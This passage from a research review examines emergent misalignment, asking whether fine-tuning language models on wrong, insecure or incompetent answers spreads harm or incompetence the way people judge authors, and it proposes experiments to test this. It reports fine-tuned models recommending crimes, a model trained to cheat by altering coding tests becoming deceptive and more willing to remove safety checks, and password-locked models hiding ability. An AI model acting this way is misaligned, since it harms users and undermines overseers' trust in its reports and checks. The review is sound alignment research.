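Nadaf then removed this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, caused as many as 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

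These results fit the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already represent. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad answers it was trained to give, even on the subject of its training examples, so there may have been no bad behavior left to spread to other subjects. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the subspace carries misalignment in particular or the ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf also tested only one model.

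In that model, the teaching control did not work as it had in GPT-4o. Models fine-tuned on ordinary requests for code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models fine-tuned on the teaching requests did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first step of training pushed the model slightly further toward misaligned answers when the requests were ordinary than when they were for teaching, but the final answers did not show this difference. The model's size may be part of the reason, since Betley and colleagues would be very surprised if weak models could infer malicious intent from a set of examples.

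The account also implies that bad work in several subjects should be stronger evidence about an author than the same amount of bad work in one. Nadaf found a small effect of this kind in the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers. Of the answers the model wrote itself, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but chance could explain the difference.

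The choice of descriptions is the main limitation for the question of competence. A reckless adviser doesn't care enough about harming people, but she may be perfectly competent. A closer test would compare descriptions of a competent speaker and an incompetent one.

### Copying people or inferring correctly

The human-mimicry account has two versions, which make different predictions when people's judgments are wrong. On the *copying version*, a fine-tuned model generalizes the way people judge, including their biases. On the *inference version*, it generalizes according to which kinds of author actually write text like its fine-tuning data.

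If dishonest people are just as good at their jobs as honest people, then the participants in Stellar and Willer's experiments were mistaken, because they rated a man as less competent at work when he had acted immorally. Fine-tuning a model on dishonest answers would also make it less competent if it generalized as those participants did, but wouldn't change its competence if it generalized correctly.

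Published statements of the account mostly fit the inference version. Marks and colleagues explain the effect of insecure code by saying that a person who inserts security holes is more likely to want to harm people, which is a claim about programmers rather than about how observers judge them. According to Betley and colleagues, the best current explanation is that models infer a malicious intention behind the training data and generalize it. Nadaf describes competently bad data as evidence about who produced it. None proposes that models also copy people's errors of judgment.

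The hypothesis closest to the copying version comes from Deas and McKeown (2025). In *Artificial Impressions*, they suggest that language models learn stereotypes about groups from the way people write, much as humans do. But they studied models' impressions of users and did not apply the idea to fine-tuning.

The two versions may also be hard to separate in practice, because a language model learns about people from what people write. If novelists like clever villains, a model could correctly infer from novels that malice goes with ability, even if this isn't true of real criminals. There is some evidence that stories matter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that strongly affects misalignment, and according to Marks and colleagues, this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data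 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

However, fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial requests and answers based on the same content did. The persona account should predict roughly this, because an answer to a user is evidence about the assistant, whereas a story about a villain is evidence about the villain.

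One could look for human biases more directly by asking models to judge people. Deas and McKeown had three small models write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous," and then asked the same models whether the writers were warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. When the question was phrased as if the user were asking what the model thought of them, the models were right only 48% to 57% of the time, which is about chance, because they strongly tended to give the flattering answer. When the question was about the writer of a text, they were right 60% to 81% of the time. Simple classifiers that used the models' activations did better, so the activations seem to contain information about the writer that the models' answers leave out.

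A tendency to call people competent is not a positivity effect, and this study did not compare successes with equally extreme failures. No published test seems to have made that comparison, so it is unknown whether models asked to judge people show the asymmetry for competence.

### How able does the assistant seem at the start?

The prediction that competent training spreads further than incompetent training doesn't seem to have been published either. It follows from the positivity effect and the persona account, but only with an added assumption about what the model represents before fine-tuning.

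In the earlier examples, the observer was 50% confident that a student was able. This is an odd starting point for an AI assistant, because developers have already trained it to give accurate and helpful answers. Marks and colleagues describe insecure code as evidence against the character of "a competent, ethical assistant."

Suppose the model instead starts with a 98% probability that the assistant is able. The table applies Bayes' rule to the same invented tasks as before. Its last row gives the probability that the assistant is *exceptional*, which starts at 10%.

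| Task | Starting belief | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, able? | 50% | 62% | 2% |
| Easy problem, able? | 98% | 99% | 55% |
| Hard problem, able? | 50% | 92% | 30% |
| Hard problem, able? | 98% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Hard problem, exceptional? | 10% | 57% | 4% |

If the belief starts at 98%, a success on the easy problem raises it by less than one point and a failure lowers it by 43 points. If four-tenths of each change carries over to another subject, as in the geometry and chemistry example, the belief about that subject rises by 0.3 points after a success and falls by 17 after a failure. Incompetent training should therefore spread much further than competent training, which is the opposite of the simple prediction.

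The prediction still fails on the hard problem, where a success raises the belief by just under 2 points and a failure lowers it by nearly 3. Adding training examples doesn't change this, because a belief that starts at 98% can rise by only 2 points but can fall by 98.

The choice of scale matters, however. On the hard problem, a success multiplies the *odds* that the assistant is able by 12, and a failure divides them by about 2.4, whatever the starting belief. By this measure the success still counts for more. A researcher who counted bad answers might therefore find that incompetent training had spread further, while a researcher who compared the logarithms of the probabilities of good and bad answers might find the reverse. (On the easy problem, the failure counts for more on either scale.)

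The simple prediction works best in the last row. If the model initially treats the assistant as good but not exceptional, excellent work can change the persona a great deal. The fine-tuned model would then do better on other tasks only if it had abilities it did not normally use. Marks and colleagues point out that a persona can do no more than the underlying model can. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but training on excellent tax law work is unlikely to teach a model much chemistry.

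A strong model can write like a weak student more easily than a weak model can write like a strong one. In Reeder and Brewer's schema, the same asymmetry in people is why observers should learn more about ability from success than from failure. But if a model already performs near its limit, the asymmetry suggests that training on failures will change it more than training on successes.

A *base model*, which has had pre-training but no training as an assistant, might behave differently. It has learned to continue text by both good and bad authors, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to start near 98%. Betley and colleagues found that base models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often than assistants fine-tuned on the same code, although the researchers advise caution about the exact rates. If base models start with a lower expectation of competence, excellent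 examples could improve them more.

### When errors look deliberate

Bad luck and lack of ability are the only explanations for a wrong answer considered so far, but a capable author can also give one on purpose. Marks and colleagues list several kinds of people who might put security holes in code: people who are malicious, who want to sabotage users, or who are generally sarcastic. All of them act on purpose or in jest, and the list doesn't include people who are simply incompetent.

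Suppose that the model starts with a 96% probability that the author is able and honest, 2% that the author is unable, and 2% that the author is able but malicious. On an easy task, these authors give wrong answers 1%, 40% and 90% of the time, respectively. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Wrong answers so far | Able and honest | Unable | Able but malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 2% | 2% |
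| One | 27% | 22% | 51% |
| Two | less than 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Three | less than 1% | 8% | 92% |

Malice and inability start out equally unlikely, but a single error makes malice the most likely explanation. Each further error multiplies the odds of malice over inability by 2.25, because an unable author would still get most easy questions right. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on wrong answers to study incompetence might therefore make the assistant seem malicious instead. For this model, the errors would belong with the stolen wallet in the top row of the classic table.

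Signs of skill elsewhere in the answer make malice more likely. Suppose the code with the security hole is otherwise excellent, and that able authors write such code 95% of the time and unable authors 20% of the time. After one error, the probability of malice is then 61% and the probability of inability is 6%.

Difficulty has the opposite effect. On the hard problem, able and honest authors fail 40% of the time and unable authors fail 95% of the time. A malicious author who ruins nine answers in ten and honestly attempts the rest fails 94% of the time. After ten failures in a row, there would be a 52% probability that the author is unable and a 47% probability that the author is malicious, so errors on hard problems barely distinguish inability from malice.

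Changing the starting probabilities makes less difference than one might expect. The critic who argued that most insecure code comes from badly trained programmers could object to the ones used here, but even if 49% of authors are unable and only 2% are malicious, malice is slightly more likely than inability after four errors on the easy task.

A better objection is that the calculation counts each error as separate evidence. A programmer who never learned about file permissions will set them wrongly every time, so seeing the same mistake a thousand times reveals little more than seeing it once. The case for malice is stronger if the errors are varied and seem to have nothing in common except harm.

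The calculation also overstates how fast the change should happen. It makes malice nearly certain after a few errors, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time after 6,000 examples. Even a malicious person might answer many questions normally. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. The training may also favor a character who sabotages code but is otherwise decent.

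There is some evidence that more obvious errors have more effect. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong but harmless answers to mathematics problems, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst, with little loss of general ability. In their trivia examples, a mild error placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Someone might make the first error out of ignorance, but the second looks like a joke or a deliberate lie.

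One would expect this pattern if the training made the assistant seem able but malicious or sarcastic. If the training had made it seem unable, its general ability should have suffered more. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, however, attribute the result to a conflict between the answers the model gives and what it still represents as true, not to an inference about the author. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, also doubt that fine-tuned models adopt a coherent malicious persona, and think the training destabilizes the assistant's existing character.

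## What has happened when models were trained on errors or on correct work?

Language models can imitate unskilled authors as well as malicious ones. In 2021, OpenAI reported that Codex, an early model for writing code, produced buggier code when its prompt already contained bugs. A program that begins with mistakes usually has more of them later, so the most likely next line may well be a bad one.

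That finding is about prompts, however, and covers only one kind of task. For fine-tuning, the question is whether training on mistakes in one subject makes a model worse at other subjects, more harmful, or both, and whether training on correct work has any comparable effect.

### Wrong advice in eight subjects

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also answered each question correctly, in an obviously wrong way and in a subtly wrong way. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and repeated this with three random seeds, which vary the randomness in training. They did the same with secure and insecure code.

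They then asked each model 44 questions on other topics. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

The models trained on correct answers showed no misalignment. Every set of wrong advice caused a good deal of misalignment, more than insecure code did, and the amount was similar across all eight subjects. For example, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

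Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. In one health example, a user gets nosebleeds after visiting a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, while the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which suggests some medical knowledge used badly. If signs of skill make malice a more likely explanation than ignorance, the subtle errors should have the larger effect. But the grading may also have contributed to the difference. The researchers replaced absurd or satirical answers with new samples, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such answers.

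In another experiment, the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for being wrong, without giving it example answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT." These characters are rebellious, but they don't suggest a lack of ability.

The features inside GPT-4o suggest that malicious behavior and error are partly separate. When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature, the model recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. None of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment seems to represent ignorance or incompetence. But the researchers chose features for their effect on misalignment, so they would have missed one that made the model incompetent but harmless.

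### Errors that harm nobody

Bad medical advice can injure someone, so a model trained on it might be learning to cause harm. Mathematics is a better test because its errors are less likely to hurt anyone. For example, one of OpenAI's subtly wrong answers is that Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a function under a constraint, always find the best solution overall. Training on wrong mathematics still caused about as much misalignment as training on wrong advice about health or law. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found misalignment after training on harmless errors in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports.

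In both studies, researchers asked a capable model to write the wrong answers, so most of these errors were deliberate in a fairly literal sense. If a fine-tuned model treats them as the work of an able author who is misleading the user, it is nearly right.

Failed attempts by people trying to solve a problem are better examples of incompetence. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human-written answers to mathematics questions, and separately on 6,000 functions with security holes from public code repositories. Some of these models became both incoherent and misaligned. Among those that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

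This result bears on the LessWrong dispute about whether insecure code looks malicious or unskilled. Most of the programmers behind the public repositories presumably left their security holes by accident, and training on their code had almost none of the effect of training on code where a model had inserted holes on request. A persona account would predict this difference.

The models trained on human writing may also have had much less training than those in the main experiments. They became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, or 320 to 640 examples at the usual batch size, while the main experiments used 6,000 examples. The unfamiliar style of human writing seems to have contributed, because both incoherence and misalignment fell when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the answers in four of the human datasets.

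Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came closer to separating honest error from deceit in an experiment with 12 facts about current events. For each fact, they had a model write two sets of answers that asserted the same falsehood. For one set, they told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true and had consequences. They then fine-tuned on only the questions and answers, without these instructions.

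The answers from the coherent false world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the true fact. Among models trained on the first kind of answer, those that represented the truth more strongly gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, although a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern.

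People similarly distinguish someone who repeats a falsehood he believes from someone who repeats it knowing it is false, so the result fits the human-mimicry account. It fits equally well with the researchers' own explanation, that what the model asserts conflicts with what it represents as true.

### How many errors does it take?

OpenAI's researchers also trained models on mixes of correct and incorrect answers, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took three-quarters, and the effect was mild. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

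The low threshold for health advice resembles the negativity effect for morality. A doctor who deliberately misleads one patient in four is dangerous, and his good advice to the other three does little to restore trust, since a malicious doctor could give it too.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured skill as well as misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The rest were obviously wrong or, except for code, subtly wrong. They ran each of the 35 combinations with three seeds. To measure skill, they had another language model grade the answers to 100 questions on the trained subject, and they used existing tests for misalignment.

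The first figure in each table cell is the share of poor or dangerous answers on the trained subject, and the second is the share of misaligned answers.

| Correct examples in training | Code, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% / 0% | 90% / 30% | 85% / 47% |
| 25% | 29% / 0% | 41% / 2% | 10% / 0% |
| 50% | 10% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 75% | 5% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
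| 90% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| No fine-tuning | 4% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half the training examples must be correct for a model to perform reliably. They also claim in their abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically lowers performance on the trained subject, but in the table, bad answers hardly increase at those levels.

When GPT-4o was trained on legal examples, three-quarters of which were subtly wrong, only 10% of its own legal answers were graded poor or dangerous. It may have kept most of its competence, or the grader may have missed subtle errors.

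In the code column, up to half the answers about code were bad, and none of the answers to the misalignment questions were misaligned. The zeros don't show that the models were incompetent but not malicious, because the researchers ran their tests at *temperature* 0, a setting at which a model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. At that setting, a model that would normally give a misaligned answer to each question one time in five would score 0%. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about that often after training on insecure code.

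### Did the models become less able?

Ouyang and colleagues tested skill only on the subject of the training examples, so their results can't show whether incompetence spread. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* doesn't report a general test of ability either, but it does include a wider set of 179 questions. Models trained on insecure code answered these incorrectly notably less often than models trained on bad advice. The tendency to be wrong therefore seems to extend to new questions to some degree. But a wrong answer may come from a model that can't answer the question or from one that is misleading the user.

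The best available evidence on ability comes from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. They gave their models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Models trained on trivia showed small losses on MMLU, and those trained on cooking showed some losses on IFEval. Neither loss seemed to grow steadily with the severity of the errors, whereas misalignment did.

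The models also kept knowledge that they had stopped using in their answers. When they answered new questions on the trained subject in their own words, they were about as wrong as the training answers. But when they had to choose between given answers, they still assigned a higher probability to the true one.

This makes MMLU less informative than it seems. If a model can pick the right answer on a multiple-choice mathematics test and still write wrong solutions, it could do the same in chemistry or history without any change in its MMLU score. The human-mimicry account predicts something like this for an incompetent persona, because a strong model that plays a weak student keeps its knowledge. A test of whether incompetence has spread would need to look at what the model writes in answer to ordinary questions on unrelated subjects.

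Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used a test closer to this, TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code worsened its result on TruthfulQA by 19.5 percentage points and its result on a test of deception by 23.1 points. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the model may treat undisclosed security holes as a form of deception. On that reading, the false answers on TruthfulQA were probably lies, because the increase in deception would be hard to explain if the model had only become less knowledgeable.

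### Learning a task and spreading beyond it

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open-source models on insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. For the seven training runs that led to misalignment, the researchers looked for the last saved version of the model that was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. On average, that version had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. A model can therefore learn to do one kind of bad work almost completely before its behavior elsewhere changes much, although a significance test can miss a small difference.

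Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the relation between strength and breadth more systematically. They trained five models to give either unsafe advice or flattering answers in one subject, then measured how often the models behaved that way in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, the results roughly followed

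$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 (invented values). A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of cooking questions. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the cooking rate would rise to 54%. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted different models, training lengths and amounts of data.

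Flattery spread almost completely from one topic to others. For example, a model that flattered users in 60% of its answers about law would flatter them about as often in its answers about sports. Unsafe advice spread less. An observer might generalize about people in the same way, since someone who flatters clients about their legal problems probably flatters everyone, while someone who is reckless about medicine may still be careful when cooking.

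Another result is harder to reconcile with human-like inference. A language model processes text in a series of stages called *layers*, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only some of them on unsafe medical advice. The unsafe behavior spread less to advice on home repairs when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, even when the models had learned the behavior well and gave unsafe medical advice at similar rates. The training examples were the same in both cases, so an observer would have had the same evidence about their author.

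Neither study trained a model to be unskilled without also making it unsafe, flattering or deceptive. The studies show that some traits can generalize much more broadly than others, but not how broadly competence would generalize.

### What correct work changes

GPT-4o showed no misalignment after training on correct answers, but this is weak evidence that good behavior doesn't spread, because the model showed none on the original eight questions before training either. It also had little room to improve in skill. Before any fine-tuning, it gave acceptable or better answers to 96% to 100% of Ouyang and colleagues' questions in each subject. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment tended to lose more of it.

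Training on correct work had a clear effect when the model had more room to improve. OpenAI's researchers took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it briefly on correct answers. Secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, leaving 0.1%. Correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, left 0.5%. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment.

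Correct work in one subject can therefore change behavior in many others. But the model was returning to a character it had before, so the speed of its recovery doesn't show that good examples are more powerful than bad ones. The recovery was also incomplete, since the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any fine-tuning, so it had some room to improve. Training it on correct advice and secure code either reduced this rate or left it about the same. Training it on harmless answers written by people could as much as triple the rate.

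All of this concerns morality. The most relevant evidence on competence is earlier work by Joshi, Rando and colleagues on personas and truthfulness. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated facts. They explain this with a version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning on facts makes a truthful kind of speaker more probable.

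Training a model on facts about chemistry can make it more likely to state the capital of Mongolia, but only if it has already learned the capital. The effect depends on a gap between what the model has learned and the answers it gives, and that gap is probably smaller in a model already trained to be accurate.

Correct answers can also make a model worse. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the share of legal answers graded "excellent" fell from 78% before fine-tuning to 9% after training on data that was 90% correct. The remaining errors probably weren't the main cause, since the share was 6% when half the data was wrong. The training answers may have been shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's usual ones. The study didn't include a model trained on entirely correct data, so the cause is uncertain.

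*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a similar problem on a new task. After training a model to identify harmful requests, the researchers asked it whether the user was French. The model kept answering yes when a request contained a kind of harm it had seen in training, although it would have answered correctly before the training. It had learned a habit of answering yes to these requests as well as the skill of identifying them. Adding general examples of following instructions largely fixed this.

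In other cases, fine-tuning on correct information can generalize surprisingly narrowly, as Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) report in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Models often used the same information more flexibly when it was in the prompt. If fine-tuning on a fact doesn't reliably teach a model what follows from that fact, any broad improvement would more likely come from a change of persona.

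### Answers that are odd or dishonest without being wrong

OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding problems, for instance by changing the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it became more deceptive, confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. It also became more willing to remove safety checks that kept it from reaching a goal. People might generalize from cheating in much the same way, expecting a student who cheats on exams to lie about other things but not to recommend murder.

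Other results are harder to explain. Researchers have reported some misalignment after training on crude but harmless answers and on unpopular tastes. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Hu and colleagues in which metaphorical language in the training data was enough to cause broad misalignment. None of these examples needs to contain an error, and using metaphors isn't a sign of bad character.

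A defender of the persona account could say that crude speakers are, on average, somewhat more hostile in the text models learn from. This is plausible for crude speakers, less so for people with unpopular tastes, and hard to believe for people who use metaphor. Tagade and colleagues suspect instead that any unusual training can weaken the assistant's normal character. Wrong answers are also unusual for an assistant, so some of the misalignment that follows training on them may not depend on whether they look malicious or incompetent.

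## What experiment would separate human-like judgment from other explanations?

Suppose a researcher finds that training a model on poor legal work makes it worse at chemistry, while training it on excellent legal work hardly improves its chemistry. The model may be generalizing as a client would from a bad lawyer, but the same result could appear without anything like a judgment about an author.

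No published study seems to have set out to compare how far the effects of competent and incompetent training spread, but a few experiments come close and help show what a proper test would need.

### The closest existing comparisons

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, and reports results from eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 sets of bad answers and on control sets of good answers. The models' ability was also tested before and after fine-tuning, leaving out tests on the subject of the training data. On average, the bad answers lowered scores by 1.36 percentage points and the good answers raised them by 0.14.

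The effects of training on incompetent answers spread further than those of training on good answers, but this may not reflect human-like judgment. Some of the 13 datasets teach flattery or malice instead of mistakes, the good answers were not chosen for being exceptional, and the models may have had little room to improve.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers lowered the models' scores by 22.6 points on GSM8K, a test of written mathematics problems, but by only 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Wrong legal advice lowered ARC-Challenge scores by 10.6 points. Six sets of wrong advice from OpenAI's experiments, none about mathematics, each lowered GSM8K scores by 2.8 to 5.6 points. So incompetence may spread a little to other subjects, although one would want to subtract the change in each control before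 attributing these drops to the errors.

EMERGE's hallucination results support the same conclusion. The original models gave false answers 18% to 46% of the time, so they had room to improve. Training on bad answers clearly raised that rate, and training on good answers also raised it very slightly.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers from a chemistry forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The larger effect of the downvoted answers fits a persona account, but the misalignment from the upvoted answers doesn't, because we have no reason to expect harm from a chemist whose answers other chemists like. They measured misalignment but not skill, so we don't know whether the upvoted answers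 made the models better at anything. People may also have downvoted some answers for being rude or off-topic.

The best evidence that the benefits of training on competent answers can spread comes from models with a lot of room to improve. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these models on good answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long written answers, a single good answer was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on good answers to one recognizable group of problems also improved answers to other groups, and fine-tuning could restore abilities locked with a different password.

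This effect is much larger than one would expect from an observer who sees a single success. But the researchers had just taught the model to switch between strong and weak answers, so one good answer may only have prompted it to switch to strong ones. Like the misaligned GPT-4o that recovered after a little training on correct answers, the model was returning to something it already did.

### What the rival explanations imply for competence

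*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a paper from the University of Chicago, tested whether misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. The researchers ran the original models on the training prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from that average. After the models were fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, their answers tended to be more evil on prompts closer to the average. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning.

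The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the model layer with the best result. In the three advice datasets, but not in insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which by itself leaves more room for an evil answer.

The training and test prompts must also be similar in format. When the researchers rewrote the same content as either advice or code, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. People would presumably judge a doctor's reckless advice just as harshly if she wrote it as code.

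Distance says nothing about whether competent training should spread further than incompetent training. Let *d*(*x*) be the distance of a test prompt *x* from the training prompts. A simple version of the explanation is

$$\text{shift}(x) = A \times f(d(x)),$$

where *A* is how strongly the training changed the model and *f* falls as distance grows. If the competent and incompetent datasets use the same prompts, then *d*(*x*) is the same for both. One dataset may have a larger *A*, but both should affect the same test prompts most, and the effects should fade with distance at the same rate.

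This doesn't rule out human-like judgment, since people also generalize more to similar tasks. A client who sees a bad tax return will doubt the accountant's bookkeeping more than her cooking. The researchers argue against the persona account because models that were only told to be evil showed no link between distance and evilness. But an instruction to be evil explicitly covers every topic, whereas bad medical advice is evidence about a doctor and only indirectly about anything else.

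Another explanation is that the spread comes from overtraining, which means continuing to train a model after it has learned the task. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code seldom misaligned open models consistently, and that the misalignment usually appeared only after the models had nearly learned the task. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, so that each example changed the weights less. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

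If this is right, a fair experiment would compare saved versions of the competent and incompetent models that have learned their tasks equally well, rather than versions trained on the same number of examples. A model that already writes good answers learns the competent task almost immediately but may need many examples to learn to write bad ones. Any asymmetry due to overtraining should disappear when both models have only just learned their tasks. But if the model draws conclusions about an author, some of the spread should begin with the first few examples.

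Overtraining can't fully explain even misalignment. In a further experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein, training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models after they had learned, on average, only 39% of the task. They think this happened because medical recklessness is close in meaning to test questions about harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and found none that taught the task equally well while leaving the model's other behavior notably better aligned.

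Zhang and colleagues also studied the model's state before fine-tuning, which they call its prior. They recorded the activations that each test question produced in the original model and used them to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, so some questions seem to be vulnerable from the start. But different training sets affected the same questions differently, so the prior alone doesn't explain the results.

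Fine-tuning may undo some of the training that made the model a good assistant, and this forgetting is one reason the prior might matter. Suppose an assistant gives good answers 80% of the time and its pre-trained model did so 50% of the time. If fine-tuning on anything moves the assistant a fifth of the way back to the pre-trained rate, its own rate falls to 74%, whether the examples were good or bad. Without a neutral training set for comparison, researchers could mistake this loss for the spread of incompetence.

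The prior also includes what the model has learned about which behaviors go together. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used an earlier stage of training to link two behaviors, then fine-tuned the model to show only one of them. Both became more common, whereas only the trained behavior did without the earlier stage. This held for all three pairs tested.

A researcher could use the same method to study ability. In the geometry example, the spread to chemistry depends on how much more common chemistry ability is among good geometry students than among other students. The researcher could teach one copy of a model that two invented subjects attract the same talented people, teach another copy that they don't, and then fine-tune both on excellent work in one subject. If excellence spreads to the other subject only in the first copy, the spread depends on what the model learned about people. That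 would support the version of the mimicry account in which models infer correctly, although a simpler account based on learned associations would also predict this result.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose the last rival explanation, that misalignment comes from asserting what the model still represents as false. Correct answers create no such conflict, so training on incompetent answers should do much more damage than training on competent ones does good. The damage should mostly be dishonesty or harm, and it should be greatest when the model represents the right answer most strongly.

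### Four kinds of answer to the same questions

The human-mimicry account covers both morality and competence, so the test needs moral, immoral, competent and incompetent answers. All four kinds should respond to the same prompts, because otherwise differences in distance could explain the results.

For example, a bank's customer might ask its assistant which of two loans is cheaper. In the competent answer, the assistant gets a difficult calculation right, including fees and early repayment. In the incompetent answer, it makes an honest mistake in the calculation. In the moral answer, it tells the customer that a rival bank has a better offer, and in the immoral answer, it hides a fee. Skill is ordinary in the moral and immoral answers, and honesty is ordinary in the competent and incompetent ones, so each pair varies only one trait.

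A fifth set, made up of ordinary, honest answers, would show how much fine-tuning on these prompts changes a model by itself. Subtracting that change would remove the effect of forgetting from the comparison. The fifth set would also provide the neutral baseline that several of the experiments on people lacked.

The good and bad answers should be equally extreme, since the asymmetries in human judgment seem to depend on how extreme the behavior is. People can rate how good or bad each answer is. The researcher should also measure how much each answer reveals about its author, but should not match the answers on this, since it is the difference under study. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), classifiers that inferred an agent's moral alignment from its behavior were right 43.0% of the time for evil alignments and 30.5% for good ones. A similar test on the loan answers would show whether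 competent answers identify a competent author better than incompetent answers identify an incompetent one.

The most useful addition would be to have people read a sample of the training answers and estimate how well the same author would do on each test question, for example in chemistry or cooking. If a model copies human judgment, its changes on these questions should follow people's estimates even where the estimates are wrong. If it infers correctly, its changes should follow data on how skills correlate in people, such as exam results.

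The loan questions should also vary in difficulty. In the earlier Bayesian examples, an observer learned more from success on a hard problem and from failure on an easy one. If incompetent answers spread furthest when the questions were easy, and competent answers spread furthest when they were hard, the model would appear to be reasoning the same way.

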